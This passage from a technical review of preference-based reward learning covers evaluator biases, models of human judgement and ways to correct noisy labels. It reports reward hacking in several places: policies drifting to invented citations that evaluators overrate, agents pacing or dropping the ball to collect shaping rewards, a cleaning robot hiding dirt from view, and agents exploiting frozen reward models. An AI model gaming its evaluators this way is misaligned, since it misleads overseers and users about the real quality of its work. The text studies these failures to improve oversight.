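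| $\beta = 1$ | 65% | 35% | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 9% | 91% | 8.7 | −2.2 |

A little training helps, because most of what the reward model learned is correct. With a weaker penalty, the policy moves to the answers that evaluators overrate, and the true reward falls below its starting value while the judged reward keeps rising. If 5% of the labels had been wrong at random instead, more than 99% of the answers would be correct at $\beta = 0.5$.

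The overall error rate is 5% in both cases, but with the shared bias, evaluators misrank 98% of the pairs that contain one invented source. The guarantees for random errors require an error rate below one half for every pair. Training also makes the policy produce more of the answers that evaluators misjudge, so an error rate measured on the first model's answers does not reliably predict the rate on the trained model's answers.

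Checking how often evaluators agree wouldn't reveal the problem. In this example they agree on 99% of the pairs, and the formula for converting agreement into error gives an error rate of less than half a percent.

### Attention to the end, and rewards for progress

An evaluator may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. *B-Pref* simulates this with its Myopic evaluator, which gives the first ten steps of a 50-step clip only about 1% of the total weight, so a stumble in those steps hardly affects the ranking.

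The harm from this neglect should depend on where the clips come from. If a program cuts them at random from long runs, the same movement comes near the end of some clips and near the start of others, so the neglect affects all movements about equally and acts much like extra noise. But the last paragraph of a written reply always comes at the end, so an evaluator who skims will consistently favour replies with a strong ending. There is little evidence about how real evaluators weigh the parts of a clip. Their choices do depend on the situation in which a clip ends, but they may have good reason for this, since that situation affects what can happen next.

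Evaluators also tend to reward signs of progress. This helped in the driving game Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues thought it might also help in games that require a lot of exploration. Their evaluators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but these labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere.

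Rewarding progress can give an agent more reward for pacing back and forth than for finishing its task. For example, an agent stands five steps from a door and gets a reward of 10 for opening it. Evaluators like to see it approach, so the reward model also gives 1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. Walking straight to the door and opening it earns 15 in total. Pacing for 100 steps earns 50, and the total keeps growing for as long as the run lasts.

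If each step away from the door earned −1, pacing would earn nothing and the agent would go to the door. More generally, a bonus doesn't change which policy is best if it equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because the bonuses along any route that returns to its starting point then add up to zero. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. To produce it, evaluators would have to penalize every retreat by as much as they reward the matching advance, while watching clips less than two seconds long and without knowing what reward their answers imply.

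In Pong and Breakout, the evaluators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. A player has to hit the ball to win, but the evaluators' labels made hitting it a goal in itself. Human labels were better than simulated ones only in Beam Rider, and Ibarz and colleagues think the evaluators' encouragement probably helped there.

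### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by something else. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and stop just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the first car has lost nothing yet and the second has lost a little, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

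Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition of regret uses expected rewards, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the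 ticket wins.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare short clips of the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for a model based on regret, 0.62 for one based on partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. The regret model predicted those answers better than the partial return model, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

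The participants' preferences also depended on how the van's prospects changed during a clip, which someone judging by partial return alone would ignore. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the correlation between the change in prospects and the participants' choices was at least 0.3.

If people judge by regret, the usual reward model is built on a wrong assumption about every evaluator. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why it often works anyway. The reward model is trained to give each step a number so that the sums of these numbers explain people's choices. When people judge by regret, that number is the advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. For the van, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. An agent that maximises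 these numbers takes the best action every time, and it learns quickly because each step's number shows immediately whether the action was good.

This is exactly true only if the learned advantages are exact. Suppose the learned values are wrong in a block of four neighbouring cells, so that every step around the block gets 0.1, even the steps that lead away from the goal. A van that circles the block earns 0.4 on every lap and would get nothing for reaching the goal, so it never arrives. The agent that paced in front of the door failed in the same way. An advantage also depends on the surroundings in which people judged it. If someone builds a wall across the van's route, steps that used to be worth 0 now lead into the wall, but a reward for reaching the goal would still be correct.

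In the 2022 study, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model when the set of human labels was small. With larger sets, both models did so every time. However, the partial return model's success depended on a second batch of labels, which the researchers had collected purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that acts at random.

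People can probably judge either way, depending on what they are told. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only what happened in the clip, which should have moved them towards judging by partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to bring people's judgements closer to the rule that a learning algorithm assumes.

### What evaluators believe about the agent

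An evaluator who judges decisions must have some idea of what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that steers perfectly. An evaluator who believes the trained car will steer perfectly prefers the cliff road, and a car that steers less well may learn from her label to take that road and fall.

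In their model, the evaluator compares the advantages of actions under the policy that she expects the agent to follow. The ideal expectation is usually something less than perfection. It corresponds to the best policy that training could produce from the available pairs, however they were labelled. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between her estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. The expected total reward $J$ of the trained policy then satisfies

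$$J_{\text{trained}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a misjudgement of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 100. The proof assumes single-step clips, an evaluator who makes no accidental errors, and a policy that is consistent with every label and can choose its action independently in each situation.

Dandekar and colleagues tested more flexible policies in a small grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent chose a random action in a fixed share of its moves, and a simulated evaluator assumed a value for that share, either correct or incorrect. The table gives the trained policy's average return.

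| Random moves the evaluator assumes | Agent makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that made 10% random moves, for which assuming perfection worked better. The largest loss came from underestimating the perfect agent, whose return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when the evaluator assumed 30% random moves. At least in this grid, underestimating an agent can therefore reduce the return more than overestimating it.

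Another experiment tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious drive more often than those who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$).

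The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, not counting ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 46 people per group and only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The result shows that a video can influence labels, but not what evaluators believe when nobody has influenced them, or whether those beliefs are wrong.

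### Facts hidden from view

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a person who chooses between two packages, can't judge the cheaper one on its merits, and picks the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know she couldn't evaluate the cheaper one concludes that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about her options treats her choice as the worst possible one under her true reward, and so learns nearly the opposite of what she wants.

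The same reversal can happen with clips. Suppose one cleaning robot has swept half the dirt into a visible pile, and another has pushed all of it under the carpet. An evaluator who sees only a picture of the floor prefers the second robot. She has read the picture correctly, and any other evaluator who saw it would agree with her. The reward model therefore learns to give hiding dirt a higher reward than collecting it.

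Christiano and colleagues avoided this kind of error when they dropped the invisible torques from the goal. They could do this because the torques didn't matter much in their simulation. On a real robot, the torques might wear out the motors, and the policy would not have been trained to avoid them.

An evaluator's inability to check some property of an answer does little harm as long as that property correlates with something the evaluator can see. In an early model's answers, careful wording may usually accompany correct facts, so an evaluator who rewards careful wording mostly rewards correct facts too. Training weakens this correlation, because the policy can often change its wording more easily than it can get the facts right.

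### Length, confidence and flattery

Longer replies often contain more useful information, so a preference for length is partly justified. The bias is the bonus evaluators give for extra words that add nothing. It can be too small to notice in the labels and still shape the policy. If evaluators give a bonus of 0.1 for 100 useless words, they choose the longer of two equally good replies 52.5% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer reply by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or 7.4. For 500 useless words, the factor is about 22,000.

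A reward model can favour longer replies for reasons other than its evaluators' preferences. When Wu swapped half of the labels at random, leaving no overall preference for either reply, the smaller reward model's scores correlated more strongly with length than with the original labels in place.

Evaluators who can't check the facts favor confident replies. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 70% of the time, and evaluators notice one in three of its wrong answers. If the model always states its answer as certain, they will catch an error in only 10% of its replies. In the other 90%, the reply looks more competent than one that admits doubt, even though the doubt is justified. Lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated inaccurate medical answers about as valid as doctors' answers, which suggests that evaluators without specialist knowledge would miss many such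 errors.

Preferences for flattery, unlike most personal tastes, can add up across a group of evaluators instead of canceling out. If half the evaluators hold one political view and half the other, their preferences for replies that share their view largely cancel. But if each evaluator's view appears in her prompt, the labels all favor replies that agree with the person who wrote the prompt, and a reward model can learn this as a general rule even though the evaluators disagree with one another. Telling evaluators to mark flattery down may not be enough, since the two experts in *What Users Cannot See* agreed only moderately on how far a reply endorsed what the person had said.

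When outputs are too hard to check in the time available, evaluators' error rates can be higher after a model has trained on their approval than before.

### How accurate the model of the evaluator must be

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people judge, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this question for demonstrations, where a program infers a reward from what a person does.

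Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This can happen in any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and with any set of demonstrations and any assumed model. There could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward differs so much from the inferred one that the squared error in its parameters is more than half of the largest possible error.

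Hong and colleagues construct this person by making her overrate exactly the actions that were recorded. In one example, she chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her true reward favours low numbers, but she overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. If the only recorded choice is 1, the program infers that she likes high numbers. They think such a person is unlikely, because her bias has to match the recorded actions.

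Their second result gives a condition that rules her out. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model assumes. If the logarithm of the probability of every action curves downwards in the parameters by at least a constant $c$, under both $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

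The right-hand side contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Some ordinary tasks break the condition. Hong and colleagues found a nine-cell grid where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

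In the experiments, small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Some of the simulated people underestimated the role of chance, some overvalued immediate rewards, and others were still learning the task. The experiments also used recordings of ten real people steering a lunar lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour.

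These results are encouraging, but the rewards were simple: in each experiment the only unknown was a single number, either the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. The theorem also bounds only the error in the reward's parameters. It does not bound the loss in performance of a policy trained on that reward, which in some environments can be large even when the error in the reward is small.

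Comparisons are also harder to learn from when a reward has several parameters, because one pair may not test them all. A pair of answers without sources, for example, carries no information about what a source is worth, so the required curvature can exist only on average over many pairs. If few pairs test a feature, its average curvature is small and the bound is weak. Suppose evaluators give a feature a bonus of $b$ that the model doesn't allow for, and that in a few pairs only one reply has the feature and the two replies are otherwise equally good. An average divergence of 0.001 over all pairs is consistent with a $b$ of 0.4 if 5% of pairs test the feature, and with a $b$ of about 3 if only 0.2% do. The model can therefore predict evaluators almost perfectly overall and still be badly wrong about a rare feature, as with the invented sources.

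*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality distorts the inferred reward much more than the irrationality itself does. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. A program built on the assumption that she sees both will infer that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. It avoids this mistake if it is given how far ahead she looks. The same should hold for an evaluator's bonus $b$. A developer who knew $b$ could subtract it from the learned reward, but the labels alone aren't enough to separate it from $r$.

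### What fresh labels can correct

Fresh labels collected during training solve part of this problem, because evaluators can mark down new behaviour that the reward model overrates. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of fresh labels by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with fresh labels, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, their predicted reward rose steeply while their game score collapsed. Agents kept exploiting the reward model in this way only when it was frozen.

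The new agents failed partly because fresh labels are collected on the behaviour of the agent being trained. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated evaluators whose choices were uncertain in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts but not biased. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling and kept the number of labels fixed. With more training between rounds, the first agent did better, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward did worse.

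McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer training filled the dataset with clips of good running, leaving few labels for the stages between flailing and running that a new agent has to pass through. In a second task, where an agent had to stay in one of two rooms, the labels gave little information about the other room, and some reward models gave it very high values by accident. Averaging five reward models fixed this without changing how the first agent behaved. Both tasks were simple, so averaging may not work on harder ones. A developer who keeps only the first policy may not care about these failures, but one who wants to reuse the reward for a new model should test it by training a policy from scratch.

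Fresh labels correct the reward model where it differs from the evaluators, but they repeat the evaluators' own biases. The evaluators whose encouragement produced the reward pits labelled fresh clips throughout training, and the agent still got stuck.

Some biases weaken when training exaggerates them. An evaluator who likes an extra paragraph may lose patience with ten, and her labels will then limit length. Other biases persist because evaluators don't notice the exaggeration. Once 91% of a model's answers cite invented sources, evaluators who never look up a source will still prefer those answers to the correct ones.

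## Making rankings more reliable

A remedy for occasional slips in rankings may do nothing about consistent errors, or may make them worse. An evaluator who presses the wrong key will probably rank the pair correctly if she sees it again, but one who never looks up sources will prefer the invented citation every time.

### Several votes on one pair

The simplest remedy for slips is to show each pair to several people and keep the majority answer. If three evaluators each pick the wrong behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

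$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3.$$

If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of ranking a pair wrongly, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five evaluators, this falls to 5.8%. But if something about the pair misleads people, so that each of them is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raises the error to 64.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, their vote is wrong as often as a single evaluator.

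In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' study, the majority labels often differed from the hand-written reward, even with fifty votes per pair. Apart from the ties, independent mistakes can explain very little of this disagreement. If each person were wrong 40% of the time, a majority of fifty would be wrong only about 8% of the time, counting an even split as half an error.

Each vote takes evaluators' time, so a developer has to choose between three votes on one pair and one vote on each of three pairs. By the label-cost factor, a label with a 20% error rate is worth 0.36 of a correct one, so three single labels on different pairs are together worth 1.08. The majority label from three votes on one pair has a 10.4% error rate and is worth 0.63. Single labels on different pairs are the better choice at every error rate, because a majority of three is never worth more than 2.25 single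 labels. A developer can save some votes by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. At a 20% error rate, this takes 2.32 votes per pair on average and produces a label worth 1.74 single ones, so labeling separate pairs is still more efficient.

The calculation assumes that the reward model pools similar pairs, so that a correct label on one can offset a wrong label on another. A network that memorises each label separately would gain more from repeated votes on the same pair. Repeated votes are also useful when new pairs are hard to produce, or when the developer needs correct labels for particular pairs, as in a test set.

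Taking the majority also discards information. With 20% errors, a 3–0 vote is right 98.5% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 80% of the time, no better than a single vote, yet both become the same label. Majority labels exaggerate the gaps between rewards too. At a true gap of 1, a hesitating evaluator picks the better behaviour 73% of the time, but the majority of three does so 82% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels therefore gives a gap of 1.53, and it turns a true gap of 2 into 3.20. Recording a 2–1 vote as (0.67, 0.33) avoids this distortion and keeps the difference between a close vote and a unanimous one.

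### Changing how people judge

Some labels introduce errors into the reward model because evaluators don't judge clips the way the learning algorithm assumes. The usual algorithm assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip (its partial return), but people often judge how good the decisions were (measured by regret). Researchers have mostly tried to change the algorithm to fit how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead reports an attempt to change how people judge clips without changing what they want.

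The participants learned a delivery game on a grid, in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. Everyone knew these values, including the control groups. The researchers then tried to influence how people used the values to compare two clips, in three ways:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
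- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise using it, with feedback.
- They changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In a repeat of the training experiment, people learned the rule in the delivery game but then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. A repeat of the question experiment used a version of the delivery game with tunnels that lead to a random exit. When outcomes depend on chance, regret differs from a third quantity, the change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck. The question for this third quantity was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

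| Intervention | Intended rule | People (with / without it) | Labels closer to the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes, $p < 0.01$ | yes |
| | regret | 43 / 42 | yes, $p < 0.01$ | yes |
| Training | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, $p < 0.01$ | no, worse |
| | regret | 10 / 10 | yes, $p < 0.01$ | yes |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, $p < 0.01$ | yes |
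| | regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| New question | partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, $p < 0.05$ | yes |
| | regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |
| New question, game with chance | change in expected return | 10 / 10 | slightly, not significant | yes |
| | regret | 10 / 10 | slightly, not significant | mixed |

The last column shows whether the learned reward led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did. The researchers judged this from graphs. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the reward learned from their labels was worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, since labels based on partial return may not be enough to identify the reward. Wording can also have unintended effects. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards ranking by regret, although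 the researchers had written it for a different rule.

Displaying the numbers requires a known reward, so it can't help a developer who is trying to learn the reward. Training takes effort, and people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game than people trained in partial return. They also had less room to improve, because the untrained group already judged largely by regret. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small. Most of the groups had nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual labels, about 50 per person, so the $p$ values make the evidence look stronger than such small groups can support.

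Whether this intervention helps evaluators or steers them depends on where the goal comes from. In these experiments the researchers set the goal for everyone, so the intervention could only change how people applied it. Outside the laboratory, evaluators bring their own goals, which the same intervention can replace. For example, someone comparing two driving clips may care about safety. If the question asks which clip has the better immediate outcome, she should choose the one that ends with the car still undamaged, even if it is about to hit a wall. Her answer is honest, and the algorithm can use it if it assumes that people judge clips by partial return and if the data also include clips of the crash. Without those clips, the data won't reflect her concern for safety.

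A developer can check for this by training one policy on labels from the plain question and another on labels from the reworded one, then asking the evaluators to compare the results without further instructions. If the evaluators prefer the second policy, the rewording helped them express what they wanted. The researchers also suggest collecting labels under several rules and combining them. For example, if someone buys a lottery ticket, labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

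### Choosing pairs that people can answer

Developers often ask evaluators to compare the pairs of behaviours that the reward model ranks with the least confidence. Confidence may be low because the model needs more training data, or because the behaviours are so similar that people can't tell them apart either. In the second case, the evaluators' answers won't be very useful.

The expected information from a question makes this distinction. It is the uncertainty about the evaluator's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known:

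$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. For one pair of clips, the first function puts A ahead by 0.2 and the second puts B ahead by 0.2. For another pair, each lead is 3 instead of 0.2. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so it doesn't show which pair is more useful to ask about. On the first pair, an evaluator would be close to guessing whichever function is right, so her answer gives only 0.007 bits of information about which one is. On the second pair, she would usually choose the clip that the correct function favors, so her answer gives 0.72 bits, about 100 times as much.

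*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2019) proposed choosing questions by this quantity, so that the choice accounts for the evaluator's uncertainty as well as the robot's. The method doesn't favor a pair just because it is easy to rank. If both reward functions predict that a clean step beats a fall, the evaluator's answer contains almost no information.

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, a method that would also pick the second pair in the example. It did worse than random choice on some of their tasks, which shows that disagreement isn't enough. Reward models can disagree strongly about clips that people find confusing, such as those from Qbert. The formula fails in the same way if it assumes that the evaluator can see everything the reward depends on. A developer could estimate which kinds of pairs people can compare from how often they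 choose "cannot compare" for each kind.

Better selection of comparisons reduces hesitation and some errors of perception, and requires only computing time. It doesn't prevent slips and can't correct a bias that evaluators share. It also gets harder late in training, when the policy may have only fine distinctions left to learn.

### Softer labels and a corrected loss

The remaining remedies leave the evaluators alone and change how the reward model uses their labels. Label smoothing moves every label a little towards a tie:

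$$y' = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, smoothing changes a label of 1 to 0.95, which brought only marginal gains in *B-Pref*. This limits overconfidence because a single label can't push the gap between two rewards beyond 2.94, but it also shrinks the fitted gap, which slips already shrink. If 90% of evaluators prefer A and 20% of answers are slips, smoothing reduces the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.92.

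The constant slip term of Christiano and colleagues corrects the shrinkage by changing the predicted probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues change the loss instead. Let $L_A$ be the ordinary loss for the label "A is better" and $L_B$ the loss for "B is better". When the evaluator answers A, training uses

$$\tilde{L}_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A - \varepsilon\,L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With an error rate of 20%, this is $1.33\,L_A - 0.33\,L_B$. Suppose the evaluator prefers A and reports it correctly in 80 of 100 cases. The average corrected loss is

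$$0.8\,(1.33\,L_A - 0.33\,L_B) + 0.2\,(1.33\,L_B - 0.33\,L_A) = L_A,$$

exactly what error-free labels would have given. The wrong labels cancel out on average, although nobody knows which ones they are.

Like the slip term, the correction works only if the developer knows the error rate at least roughly. Suppose the true rate is 20%, but the developer assumes 30%. If A gets 74% of the labels in a pair, the corrected share of evaluators who prefer A would be $(0.74 - 0.30)/0.40$, or 110%, which no finite reward gap can produce.

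The corrected loss also gives individual labels more influence. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 5 and the evaluator chooses B. With an assumed error rate of 5%, a slip term cuts the label's force from 0.99 to 0.11, while the corrected loss raises it to 1.05. Labels that agree with the model also keep widening the gap. With 20% errors, their force never drops below 0.33, so if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap widens. Averaging over many labels prevents this, but a flexible network with one label per pair needs early stopping or some other restraint.

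### Discarding and reversing suspect labels

A program can try to find the wrong labels instead of correcting for errors on average. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability early in training is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to filter labels for robot tasks.

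At each update of the reward model, the filter calculates the probability that the model gives to every recorded label. It reverses a label if that probability is below about 1 in 1,000. Labels that are improbable but less extreme are left out for that update, and the model trains on the rest. The cutoff for leaving labels out depends on the largest loss among the labels accepted at the previous update, plus a margin. This margin is wide at first, because new kinds of behaviour also produce improbable labels, and shrinks later.

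A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs a reasonably good model from the start. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model before the first comparison, on a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Without this step, the method with the filter scored an average of 688 on the two-legged Walker task at an error rate of 10%, compared with 749 for the unmodified method.

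The main tests used a simulated evaluator that answered from the task's reward and reversed a fixed share of its answers at random. The reversed answers were the wrong labels. The table shows results at a 30% error rate, as a score for the two walking tasks and a success rate for the two robot-arm tasks. All methods build on PEBBLE, one of the two methods from the *B-Pref* tests.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
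|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| with a symmetric loss | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| with the largest losses dropped | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing hardly helped. Dropping the labels with the largest losses came close to RIME on two of the four tasks, but the researchers gave that method an advantage by letting it drop up to 30% of the labels, the true error rate. Results varied widely between runs, especially for Hammer. On Cheetah, a running task not in the table, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on average across the five error rates.

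RIME also needs more labels as errors increase. On Walker, it scored 909 with 500 labels at an error rate of 10%, but only 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the score at 30% to 741. By the label-cost factor, reaching 909 at 30% would take about 2,000 labels, so it isn't surprising that 1,000 were too few.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labels. Five students from unrelated subjects, told only that the robot should learn backflips, gave 100 labels. Nearly 40% of these contradicted a reward that experts had written for backflips. RIME still trained the robot to do several backflips in a row, and it clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the 40% had been independent mistakes, the 100 labels would have been worth about four correct ones, hardly enough to teach a backflip. Many of the contradictions were probably close calls, or cases where the students and experts disagreed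 about what makes a good backflip.

A label that the reward model didn't predict can also be right. When a policy finds a flaw in the reward model, the evaluator's first label against the resulting behaviour contradicts the model's prediction, so a filter may discard or even reverse the label that would have exposed the flaw. These tests don't measure that risk, because the simulated evaluator's errors were unrelated to the behaviours being compared. Someone should check a sample of the reversed labels.

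### Learning the error rate from a few checked labels

Where the error rate varies from case to case, *CleanRM*, by Pan and colleagues, estimates it from a small set of labels that somebody has checked. The method works on single replies that people have marked as good or bad. For each reply $x$ it estimates two rates: $\mu(x)$, the chance that people mark a good reply as bad, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that they mark a bad one as good. From the recorded mark $m$, which is 1 or 0, it calculates a corrected mark:

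$$\hat{m} = \frac{m - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}.$$

With both error rates at 20%, a 1 becomes 1.33 and a 0 becomes −0.33. These values average out to the true mark, though they look odd for a single reply.

The method estimates the rates by comparing the corrected marks with the checked ones using optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving an unchecked reply onto a checked one grows as their texts become less similar and their marks differ more. Training adjusts the estimated rates to minimize the total penalty. If people often approved a certain kind of reply and the checkers rejected similar ones, the estimate of $\nu$ rises for that kind. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss that has a separate rate for each direction of error.

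An earlier method by the same group, SelectiveRM, needs no checked labels. It uses optimal transport to match recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar replies, but it leaves the labels that conflict most with those predictions unmatched and drops them from training. The best share of the data to keep was roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer again needs some idea of how many labels are wrong.

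The table shows how well reward models predicted the original marks on three datasets, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. TrainRef, the strongest competing method in the comparison, also uses checked labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
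| Corrected loss with one rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Correcting with a single rate helped on all three datasets, and estimating a rate for each reply helped considerably more. CleanRM only slightly outperformed TrainRef on UltraFeedback. By mean absolute error, TrainRef did better than CleanRM on the other two datasets, and several other methods beat CleanRM on each of the three datasets.

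Pan and colleagues also trained language models on these rewards and scored the safety of their replies. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores on three tests rose from 0.287 without correction to 0.515 with CleanRM, from 0.665 to 0.794, and from 0.595 to 0.750. SelectiveRM's gains were smaller in its own tests, where the same three scores for an older Qwen model rose from 0.217 to 0.268, from 0.727 to 0.745, and from 0.658 to 0.684.

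In both sets of experiments, the researchers divided each dataset's scores into good and bad, treated the resulting labels as correct, and then reversed some to make them "wrong". The UltraFeedback scores came from a language model and the HelpSteer scores from people. Any bias in those scores towards long or flattering replies therefore counted as correct. The researchers chose datasets in which an automatic check had flagged few labels, and left out HH-RLHF and SHP, where it had flagged far more.

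CleanRM used checked labels for 5% of the training data, but about 3% gave most of the benefit. A dataset of 100,000 replies would still need 3,000 to 5,000 careful judgements. That is reasonable if each check takes a minute, but not if an expert needs an hour, as in *GDPval*. Neither method has been extended to comparisons yet.

### Two remedies that failed

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage from errors by restraining the language model during training. They increased the penalty for drifting from the starting model and, separately, increased dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that it relies less on any one of them. The stronger penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse, and more dropout did significant harm. Both methods weaken what the model learns from correct labels as well as from wrong ones.

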